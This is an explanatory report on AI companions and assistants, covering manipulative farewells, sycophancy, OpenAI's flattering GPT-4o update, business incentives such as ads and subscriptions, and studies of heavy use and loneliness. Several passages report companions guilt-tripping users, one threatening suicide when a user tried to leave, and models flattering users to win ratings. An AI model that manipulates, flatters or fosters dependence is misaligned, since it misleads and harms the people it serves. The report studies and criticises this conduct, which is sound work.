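In the most extreme case, a participant tried to end a relationship with her AI companion and it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a novel that the participant had not read. She told the researchers that the threat had left her scared to try an AI relationship again. This fits the farewell experiments, in which coercion held people briefly and made them want to quit. Gentler appeals may hold people longer. Another participant, who had decided to delete her app after an exam, said that the companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything".

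The participants' logs show that companions make unprompted pleas for reassurance and that some users respond by looking after the companion. But the study had sixteen participants, some recruited because they had posted publicly about their AI relationships, so it cannot show how common this is. It also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the pleas made anyone stay longer than they would have otherwise.

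A service can appeal to users once more when they try to delete their accounts. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* quotes a Character.AI pop-up that reads, in part, "You'll lose everything…the love we shared…and the memories we have together." Website designers call this confirmshaming, which means wording an option so that people feel bad about choosing it. The warning is useful in telling users that they will lose their conversations too, but the part about love adds no information. UBC News does not report how many users change their minds after seeing the pop-up.

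### Designed to hold, or trained to please

The deletion message is the clearest case of deliberate design, because someone at the company wrote or approved a fixed text for everyone who tries to leave. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described something similar in the app BIMOBIMO. Her companion would block her during arguments, and she would use up her free messages winning him back and then have to pay.

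It is harder to tell whether companies design the manipulative farewells. De Freitas and colleagues found none on Flourish and take this as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour, but one app is weak evidence. Chai carries advertising and sells extras, as PolyBuzz and Talkie do, yet its rate of manipulative farewells was less than a quarter of theirs, so income from longer sessions doesn't predict the rate on its own. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and users often write these characters. A clingy character may reflect its author's taste in fiction, although the company still chose to promote it.

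General assistants can produce some of the same behaviour without anyone asking for it. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight. Anyone can download and run such models, so their developers don't necessarily earn anything from longer chats. These models also endorsed users' conduct, which fits Lange's point that sycophancy follows from training on ratings, as in the GPT-4o update.

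Claims of need also appear outside companion apps. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The student whose companion said it feared he would stop talking to it was using ChatGPT, though he had already made it his partner, so the role came partly from him. Users of general assistants seem less attached on the whole. In one study De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

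A company can delete a pop-up or rewrite a character's instructions in a day, but to remove a trained tendency to agree, it has to change what the model learns from and then check that the change worked.

### Scoring the behaviour

Both the farewell audit and Cheng and colleagues' endorsement rate can provide a measure for that check. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to run audits of this kind before releasing a model. Their published scores are already dated, since the tests ran between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. When the *Science* paper appeared in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did not comment on it directly but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Schwardmann found that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time, but this does not show that they are becoming less so.

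Both measures score one reply at a time. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses harm that builds up, because a supportive message can be fine on its own but contribute to someone withdrawing from other people when it arrives every night. They analysed 114 conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users, looking for 14 behaviours associated with relying too heavily on an AI for emotional support. At least one appeared in 63% of conversations, but in fewer than 10% of the users' messages. Signs of actual harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Openly available models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration, so automatic scoring of whole conversations looks feasible. But these are the users' behaviours, so a score for a companion would also have to show what the companion did to encourage them.

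### Where warmth becomes manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues define a manipulative farewell as one that appeals to a particular emotion such as guilt, comes after the user has clearly signalled an intention to leave, and tries to override that intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. Chen and Hiniker's broader definition covers any design that exploits people's impulse to build and tend relationships so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. Both definitions depend on how a message works, and neither requires proof of intent.

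The suicide threat and "I exist solely for you" are manipulation by either test. Each gives the user a reason to stay that is almost certainly false and makes leaving feel like hurting someone. Running down a user's family or friends is also manipulation, because it weakens the alternatives to the app. Wishing someone a calm evening or remembering that they had an exam is ordinary warmth.

"You're leaving already?" is harder to classify. A friend might well say it, and in the experiment it barely raised people's intention to quit. But it was the most common tactic in the audit, and leaving out every reply that contained it lowers the share of manipulative farewells from 37% to about 25%. Fiction also complicates the count, because a character who grabs the user's arm may be what someone reading a melodrama wants, and the audit's user was a program that had expressed no preference. Follow-up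 questions are hard to classify too, because a question that shows interest in the middle of a conversation becomes pressure after the user has said goodnight.

Enjoyment is not a reliable way to sort these cases. De Freitas and colleagues reasoned that people who stay because they are having a good time are not being coerced, and they took the absence of enjoyment as evidence of manipulation. But flattery passes that test, since people rated the approving model as better and more trustworthy. It is wrong because it misinforms people who have asked for an honest opinion. Deserved approval uses the same words, so telling the two apart requires knowing what happened in the quarrel, and the assistant has usually heard only one side.

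Ana's assistant can truthfully tell her that it will be there whenever she wants to talk. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants got a similar reassurance when she told her companion that she would like to go out and meet people. It encouraged her to go, then added that until then she would always have it. That is kind to say to someone before a party, but Ana would hear it every night from an assistant she has asked to stop mentioning her friends.

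## What does the company gain when users stay?

How much the company behind Ana's assistant earns from her next visit depends on how it makes money. With a flat monthly fee, it earns nothing extra if she talks until two in the morning, but with advertising it may. The other common arrangements are payment by use and workplace licences, where an employer buys access for its staff. Companies often combine these. OpenAI sells subscriptions, advertising, workplace plans and metered use, so its reasons for wanting users to stay differ from one user to another.

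### Two customers, 10 messages and 200

Suppose one customer sends 10 messages a day, another sends 200, and each reply costs the company 0.2 cents in computing. Over a 30-day month, the light user's 300 messages cost the company $0.60 and the heavy user's 6,000 cost it $12. The table shows what the company has left each month after paying for the computing. All prices and costs are invented for illustration.

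| How the company charges | 10 messages a day | 200 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $20 a month | $19.40 | $8.00 |
| Advertising worth 0.4 cents a message on average | $0.60 | $12.00 |
| Payment by use, at 0.5 cents a message | $0.90 | $18.00 |

With a flat fee, the company wants both customers to renew but would prefer the heavy user to write less. The company would lose money on him if a reply cost more than a third of a cent. With advertising, each extra message adds 0.2 cents, but only because the advertisements bring in more than the reply costs. Charging by use also rewards volume, and this matters most for Ben, since one instruction from him can set off an hour of billable work.

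The figures for a workplace licence with a fixed price per employee are the same as for the flat fee, but Ben's employer decides whether to renew it. An employer looking for savings will probably cancel the licences that nobody uses, so the seller has a reason to make sure Ben uses his.

The table covers one month and leaves out how long people stay. If 5% of light users and 2% of heavy users cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months for light users and 50 for heavy ones (1 divided by the monthly cancellation rate). After serving costs, the company then earns $388 in total from a light user and $400 from a heavy one, even though the heavy user costs 20 times as much to serve each month. The most profitable customer sends 10 messages a day but is as reluctant to leave as the heavy user, and is worth $970. A company that charges a flat fee therefore has little reason to lengthen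 Ana's conversations but a strong reason to make her reluctant to give them up.

Few subscriptions are completely flat-rate, because companies charge more for larger allowances. In January 2026 OpenAI extended ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month plan with more messages than the free version, to every country where it offers ChatGPT. People who keep running out of free messages are likely customers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, were paying by November. The company can recover the cost of serving the rest by persuading them to pay or by showing them advertisements.

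Companion apps can charge for parts of the relationship. As described earlier, one BIMOBIMO user spent her free messages placating a companion who had blocked her, then had to pay for more. Replika began charging for erotic messages while its companions ran on an OpenAI model. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes this as the point when troubling dependence came to light. Whatever its intent, Replika was charging for something that some users already felt they couldn't do without.

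### Advertising in ChatGPT

Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* notes. OpenAI announced its own advertising plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would always offer a way to avoid ads. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

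OpenAI's advertising test began on 9 February with adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. More expensive plans had no advertisements. OpenAI said that it would label advertisements, keep them separate from the answers, and show none to users it knew or predicted to be under 18. It also kept advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. In April the company began selling ads by the click, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In December, a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* put advertising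 revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, roughly 6% of the company's total of about $50 billion.

Advertisers pay OpenAI for views or valid clicks, so an extra message can earn money only if an ad appears with it, and many messages have no ad. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* reports that a separate model reads the conversation and searches for a suitable ad, and that OpenAI's engineers call finding nothing "an ordinary, successful outcome". Asad Awan, who leads the advertising product, said in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that OpenAI does not use ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own system, and no independent audit has been reported.

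If the system works as described, Ana's talks about her loneliness earn OpenAI nothing from advertisers. The company trains its models to distinguish people discussing their own mental health, who should see no advertisements, from people reading about mental illness in general, who may see some. But someone who confides in ChatGPT every night probably also asks it about holidays and shoes. If she has left personalisation on, the system can use non-sensitive details from her earlier chats to choose which advertisements to show her. Her attachment could then earn OpenAI money indirectly, by leading her to ask ChatGPT about everything else.

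OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users on the free plan can turn off advertisements, but then get fewer free messages a day. Someone who uses ChatGPT twice a week would hardly notice the lower limit, but the people who most want more of the assistant would give up the most by opting out.

Several commentators doubt that the promises will last. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the pledge about time spent the hardest to keep. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* compared OpenAI's assurances with earlier ones from Facebook and Google that did not hold up. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, argued that selling ads by the click lets marketers compare ChatGPT directly with Google or Instagram, and that OpenAI will have to change its products if ChatGPT performs worse.

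OpenAI has already changed its advertising product in response to advertisers, who complained that they could not target particular people. It now lets them upload email addresses or phone numbers to reach specific customers, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. In September it also began testing Sponsored Agents, where clicking an advertisement opens a conversation with a chatbot that a business sponsors. Neither change breaks the January principles or shows that advertising has affected ChatGPT's own replies. But Sponsored Agents make conversation something OpenAI sells to advertisers, so a promise about time spent is harder to interpret.

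### Meta and Anthropic

A company can earn advertising money from a chatbot without showing advertisements in it. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. It said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or politics to choose advertisements. Advertising brings in about 98% of Meta's revenue, according to Advisor Perspectives. The more someone tells the assistant about their plans, the better Meta can choose what to show them elsewhere.

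Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026. It said Claude would stay free of advertising because the company wanted Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests". Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business customers instead. Its television advertisements that month mocked the idea of a therapist who interrupts a session to promote a dating site.

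Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the campaign dishonest, since OpenAI had promised not to do that. PPC Land reports that he also said Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people". His argument is partly about fairness. Without advertising, a company has to limit free use more tightly, charge users or pay for free use from other income. A person who can't afford a subscription may reasonably prefer advertisements to a lower limit.

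Anthropic has commercial reasons to want individual users to stay. In a registration document filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, it described individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the company acknowledged in the same document that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Ben is the ideal customer under this strategy. An accountant like him who comes to rely on Claude for his own drafts and recommends it to his firm could bring in dozens of licences, regardless of what he pays for his own use.

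### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company preferring a model that users came back to is OpenAI's choice of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, ten months before ChatGPT began carrying advertisements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times and describe how the company made that choice. OpenAI published its own account, which agrees with theirs on most points.

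Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, to try changes such as better memory, more recent information and the new training signal from users' ratings. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and gave these to small groups of users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product. According to four employees, users of a version known internally as HH preferred its replies and were more likely to return the next day. OpenAI's account confirms that the test users liked the model but gives no figures on return visits.

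OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each candidate model, which it calls a vibe check. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to continue the conversation and flattered users extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the New York Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

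OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and one got an encouraging reply to a mock proposal for a café serving soggy cereal. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. The restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

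In the two accounts, OpenAI trained the model on ratings and later used return visits to help choose which version to release. The accounts don't show that it trained the model to bring people back. Choosing a version by its return rate has a similar effect to training for return visits, though a weaker one, because the company can only choose among versions it has already made. If people return more often to the most flattering version, the company will choose that one, even if everyone involved wants a more useful product. The employees who noticed the problem were relying on their own judgement, which was difficult to defend when the numbers were favourable.

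### What OpenAI says it optimises for

Three months later, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It had also changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure long-term usefulness. But it still tracked how often people come back, which it treated as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

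Users returning to an assistant is evidence that it is useful. But according to the employees, return rate was also one of the measures on which HH did best. A daily return rate counts a person who checks a recipe for two minutes and a person who talks for four hours equally. It is the same whether Ana came back because last night's conversation helped her or because she could not sleep without another one. A company could keep its promise not to optimise for time spent and still favour models that encourage dependence, if dependence made people return more often.

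In the same statement, OpenAI says of a person whom ChatGPT helps, "you'll want it to do more for you and decide to subscribe". The company presents this as proof that its goals match the user's. The quote also describes a preference that the assistant fosters and the company earns money from. The company's goals can still match the user's if the assistant really helps, but the sales figures would look the same if the user only felt helped.

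OpenAI has sometimes chosen a model that people found less appealing. Outside experts interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries said that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered people less and handled signs of mental illness better. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

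By December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff that revenue would now matter more than the number of weekly users, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He also urged them to resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the company's mission. In its January advertising principles, OpenAI had promised to put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. A company can judge its performance by revenue and still limit how it pursues revenue. But that limit is hardest to respect when the company is missing its targets, and OpenAI's November revenue was nearly 20% below its internal forecast.

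### Whether a subscription removes the conflict

Charging for subscriptions greatly changes some of a company's incentives. The farewell hint that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people for about 80 extra seconds. An advertising business could earn something from that time, but a company charging a flat fee would pay for the extra replies and gain nothing, unless the habit also made people less likely to cancel. Subscribers can also leave, so a company that hopes to keep them for years has some reason to care whether they are glad they joined.

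Flattery would still be profitable for a company that charged a flat fee. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a model that approved of their conduct, which would benefit such a company every month. Attachment can also help sell subscriptions directly. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after users protested its removal in 2025. OpenAI made the HH decision when it was funded by subscriptions and investors and had no advertising in ChatGPT. That case isn't a clean test, because most ChatGPT users were on the free plan and OpenAI wanted more of them, but it shows that a company can come to value return visits without selling advertising.

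A subscription therefore removes a company's reason to prolong conversations, but the company still has a reason to make users reluctant to stop using the assistant. Removing the incentive to prolong conversations is worthwhile, and Anthropic's decision does so for Claude's ordinary subscribers, although tiered allowances bring some of it back. Any company that needs customers to renew still has a reason to make them reluctant to leave, even if it has promised never to show ads.

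### Whether competition is enough

The best reason to think that the conflict limits itself is that a company may lose users to a rival if they regret using its product. The HH episode partly supports this, since public ridicule ended the release within three days. After Anthropic's campaign against advertising in assistants, Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and its daily users rose by 11%, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. Any popular Super Bowl advertisement would have produced some of that increase. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to more than 1.2 billion a year later, so advertising did not drive people away in large numbers.

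Competition also pushed the other way. Turley's Code Orange was a response to rivals, and the complaint was that a safer model appealed to people less. Rivals win customers with what people like now, while regret may come months later. Reputation has a similar limit. Thousands of people could laugh at the soggy cereal café on the same afternoon, but only Ana reads what an assistant tells her at midnight, and to blame the assistant she would have to connect a lonelier winter with conversations she enjoyed.

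Competition should protect Ben better. If a wrong figure reaches one of his clients, he will hear about it, he will know which assistant wrote it, and he can try another one the same day. That protection depends on someone noticing the error, which becomes less likely as he leaves more of the checking to the assistant.

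## Are heavy users of chatbots worse off?

In several studies, the people who use chatbots most are lonelier and more dependent on them than lighter users. It is harder to show that chatbots are the cause, because lonely people have more reason to use them. Experiments that assigned people to use a chatbot for a few weeks found little or no harm on average. But participants were assigned only minutes of use a day, while Ana talks to her assistant every night for as long as she likes.

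### How common dependence is

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI based the estimate on its own records and definition of attachment.

Anthropic's figures are counts of conversations, not people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They were looking for disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs, judgements that don't reflect their own values, or actions that go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, so the researchers rated the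 potential for disempowerment. They also rated four conditions that might make it more likely: vulnerability, attachment, treating the AI as an authority, and reliance. Reliance here means needing the AI in order to function, which is closer to emotional dependence than to ordinary regular use.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated reliance in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Mild reliance meant habitual checking or some discomfort without the AI. Moderate reliance meant difficulty functioning and distress when the AI was unavailable. Severe reliance meant that the user could not function without it. Some users with severe reliance asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level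 scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

Anthropic puts severe reliance at about 1 in 2,500 conversations and severe attachment at about 1 in 1,200. Mild reliance was far more common, at about 1 in 150. Moderate or severe reliance appeared in 3,850 conversations, or about 1 in 390. In most of these, users seemed to have some people to turn to, but with gaps that the AI filled. In about a quarter, users had no other support, were estranged from it or rejected it. A smaller share had strong support. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and someone in a crisis may not mention the people they can turn to, so these ratings may overstate how alone users were.

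A rate per conversation can't be read as a rate per person. Suppose most users hold five conversations a week and severely dependent users hold 50. If all 50 show signs of dependence, a rate of 1 in 2,500 conversations means about 1 user in 25,000 is severely dependent. If only one of the 50 does, because the others are about recipes and spreadsheets, the same rate means about 1 user in 500. Anthropic's figure is consistent with both, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's.

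Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on Claude's words, often because the user expressed regret. Some of these users had sent a partner a message that Claude drafted and afterwards told Claude "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations well.

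One worry is that training assistants on ratings fosters dependence. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is trained to imitate raters' choices, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. Choosing replies by the model's scores made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, although thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would have favoured them.

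*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study led by OpenAI staff with colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations from late 2024 onwards. These included users seeking support and the assistant using pet names. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. They defined heavy users as those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any one day.

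Most conversations were neutral or about tasks, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. The heaviest users showed more signs of dependence and reported less contact with other people. In a survey with 4,076 responses, though, the two groups answered broadly alike. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and most people in both groups did neither. These results can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers found emotional cues three to ten times as often in speech as in typed text.

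Only the companies can run studies like these, because only they have access to the conversations. Each also chose how to distinguish attachment from dependence, and outsiders can't check the counts. Sharma and colleagues did publish their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could apply the same test, which would at least make the figures comparable.

### The 28-day trial

Counting dependent users doesn't show what made them dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 28-day trial in which personal conversations shifted people's preference towards confiding in an AI. Seven of its authors were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

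The researchers randomly assigned the 981 participants to nine groups, which differed in the subject of their daily conversations and in how they used ChatGPT. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one. Personal topics included what they were most grateful for, and impersonal topics included how historical events shaped modern technology. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that disrupts their lives.

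In the revised paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot did worse on all four measures, whichever group they were in and even after adjustment for their earlier scores. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported less loneliness and dependence among people who used voice than among people who typed, among other differences. That analysis compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, which can mislead because the expressive voice encouraged longer use, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who types for six minutes a day is therefore keener on the chatbot than most typists, while someone who talks for six minutes is typical of the voice group. If keener people are also lonelier,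 voice will appear to reduce loneliness even if it has no effect.

A related problem is that participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused harm. The researchers assigned only how people used ChatGPT and what they discussed. Suppose 100 participants begin equally lonely. In the second week, 20 of them break up with a partner, become a point lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a night instead of five. At the end, the heavy users are a point lonelier than the light ones, even though ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove the difference, because everyone started at the same level.

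The trial includes one weak test of whether time spent talking matters. People assigned to the expressive voice talked for about 40% longer than people assigned to text, and they were not significantly worse off at the end. But the extra time was less than two minutes a day, and the voice itself may have had effects. With about 330 people in each of the three voice and text groups, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of a standard deviation, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for initial scores.

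Across the whole sample, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also spent slightly less time with others. The researchers had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Companion users over a year

Most participants in that trial had never used a companion app. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and other university researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2026.

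People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing, the opposite of what the 28-day trial found for time spent. But among people who used it equally intensively, those who used it mainly for company reported lower wellbeing than the others. By one measure of companionship, this gap was wider among people who used the app more or confided in it more, but a second measure, based on how users described their chatbots, did not show a wider gap. Motives were also hard to pin down, since only 11.8% gave company as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

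People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app mainly for company, but using it that way did not appear to make up for the lower wellbeing that goes with a small circle. The researchers surveyed people once, so they could not tell whether low wellbeing came before or after chatbot use, and they say that unhappy people may be more likely to seek a companion. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), from the university's own AI institute, suggests a causal effect that a single survey cannot establish.

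Following people over time makes it easier to tell whether heavy use comes before low wellbeing or after it. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used the app at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. But people who used it intensively at the start tended to still use it intensively a year later, and intensive use at that point went with lower wellbeing. This indirect effect was small, about 0.03 standard deviations, and was similar for people who used the app for company and people who confided in it.

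The paper attributes most of the link to lost time with other people. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured in-person contact only at the second survey, together with that year's chatbot use and wellbeing. If a man had less company because his closest friend moved away, and then used a chatbot more, these data would look the same as if his chatbot use had reduced his time with others.

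The missing 63% of participants add to the uncertainty. Many had left the recruitment website. Those who came back had reported lower wellbeing at the start and had used the app less intensively, so the sample lost many of the heaviest users. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction is only as good as their model of why people dropped out.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed a broader group of about 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Repeating the survey lets researchers check whether a rise in chatbot use tends to come before or after a rise in loneliness.

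Folk and Dunn's answer depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Dunn finds it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, and considers the possibility that AI makes them lonelier more surprising and important. The evidence for that possibility comes from the weaker measure, since a single question picks up more day-to-day noise than a scale with several. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

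### Relief in the short term

Companion apps can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports experiments that measured loneliness before and after people talked to a companion. Loneliness fell after a single session, and a companion kept reducing it over a week. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the relief as equal to that from talking to a person. In another experiment, the researchers compared a full companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot limited to basic tasks. Feeling heard best explained the relief people got from the companion.

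An hour of feeling less alone has value to Ana at eleven at night, when her friends are asleep, even if it changes nothing the next morning. But the experiments measure how people feel around the time of a conversation, and the longer trials suggest that the gains do not build up. In the trial that compared Replika with word games, the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or the state of their relationships. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the lift in mood from a warm assistant faded over the month. Lila Metko's digest of another study similarly describes AI as suited to an immediate lift in mood and human relationships as doing more to reduce loneliness over time.

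Lasting harm is equally hard to find in these experiments. Suh and colleagues found no reliable sign of it in a follow-up after a year. The clearest loss, 0.06 standard deviations, went with emotional conversations in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

### Telling the explanations apart

Four explanations could account for the link between heavy use and loneliness. Chatbots may make people lonelier, perhaps by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. Both may be true, in which case each would increase the other. Or another factor, such as bereavement, unemployment or depression, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use.

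No single experiment can separate all four explanations, but two together could. In one, researchers would randomly assign people to use a chatbot either more or less and see whether their loneliness changed. In the other, they would randomly give some lonely people more human company, for example through a befriending scheme, and see whether their chatbot use fell.

| Explanation | Does changing chatbot use change loneliness? | Does more human company change chatbot use? |
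|---|---|---|
| Chatbots make people lonelier | Yes | No |
| Lonely people use chatbots more | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Something else causes both | No | No |

In practice the answers would be matters of degree and could differ between people. The evidence so far best fits "lonely people use chatbots more". Folk and Dunn found this pattern on their stronger measure, and Zhang and colleagues found that people with small social circles were the most likely to seek company from a chatbot. The trials that assigned people to use a chatbot suggest "no" in the middle column, or an effect too small to matter to most people. They can't rule out harm to someone like Ana, because the participants were mostly ordinary adults who used a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day for about a month. Nobody appears to have run the befriending experiment.

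A better version of the trial would recruit people who already use a chatbot for an hour or more a day, ask a random half to cut down for several months, and compare the two halves as assigned, whether or not people complied. Comparing only those who managed to cut down would bring back the problem that people choose how much they use a chatbot. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 people divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.06, the size of the loss in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the new trial would need about 4,400 people in each half. Researchers could recruit fewer people by adjusting for how lonely they were beforehand.

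University teams would struggle to recruit that many heavy users, but companies already run randomised tests on this scale, as OpenAI did with its candidate versions of GPT-4o. A company could add a few questions about loneliness and time with friends to such a test, repeat them for six months, and publish the results whatever they were. It has less commercial reason to do this than to measure return visits, because if the results were bad, it might have to change a product that people like.

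Even a large trial would probably miss some of the worst-affected users. Someone who can't get through the day without an assistant is unlikely to volunteer for a study that might ask them to give it up.

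## What changes when the user wants work done and not company?

Ben wants his letters written. His wish has little to do with loneliness, and the questionnaires in those studies would probably find nothing wrong with him. An assistant used for company makes people want more of it by being pleasant to talk to. One used for work can also make them want more of it because people who stop doing a task themselves may get worse at it, which makes doing without the assistant harder. If Ben drafts a little more slowly each month, handing over the next letter is sensible each time, even as his ability declines. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, makes the same point about clinicians, that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill.

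### How delegation can feed itself

The suspected cycle starts when a user hands over a task and saves effort or gets a better result. The user then practices less, so the task becomes harder to do alone, and the user wants to hand over more of it.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned this cycle into a mathematical model. It follows a person's skill, s, and the share of tasks they delegate, d, both between 0 and 1. In its simplified form:

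- rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − d)(1 − s) − f·d·s]
- rate of change of d = k·d(1 − d) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

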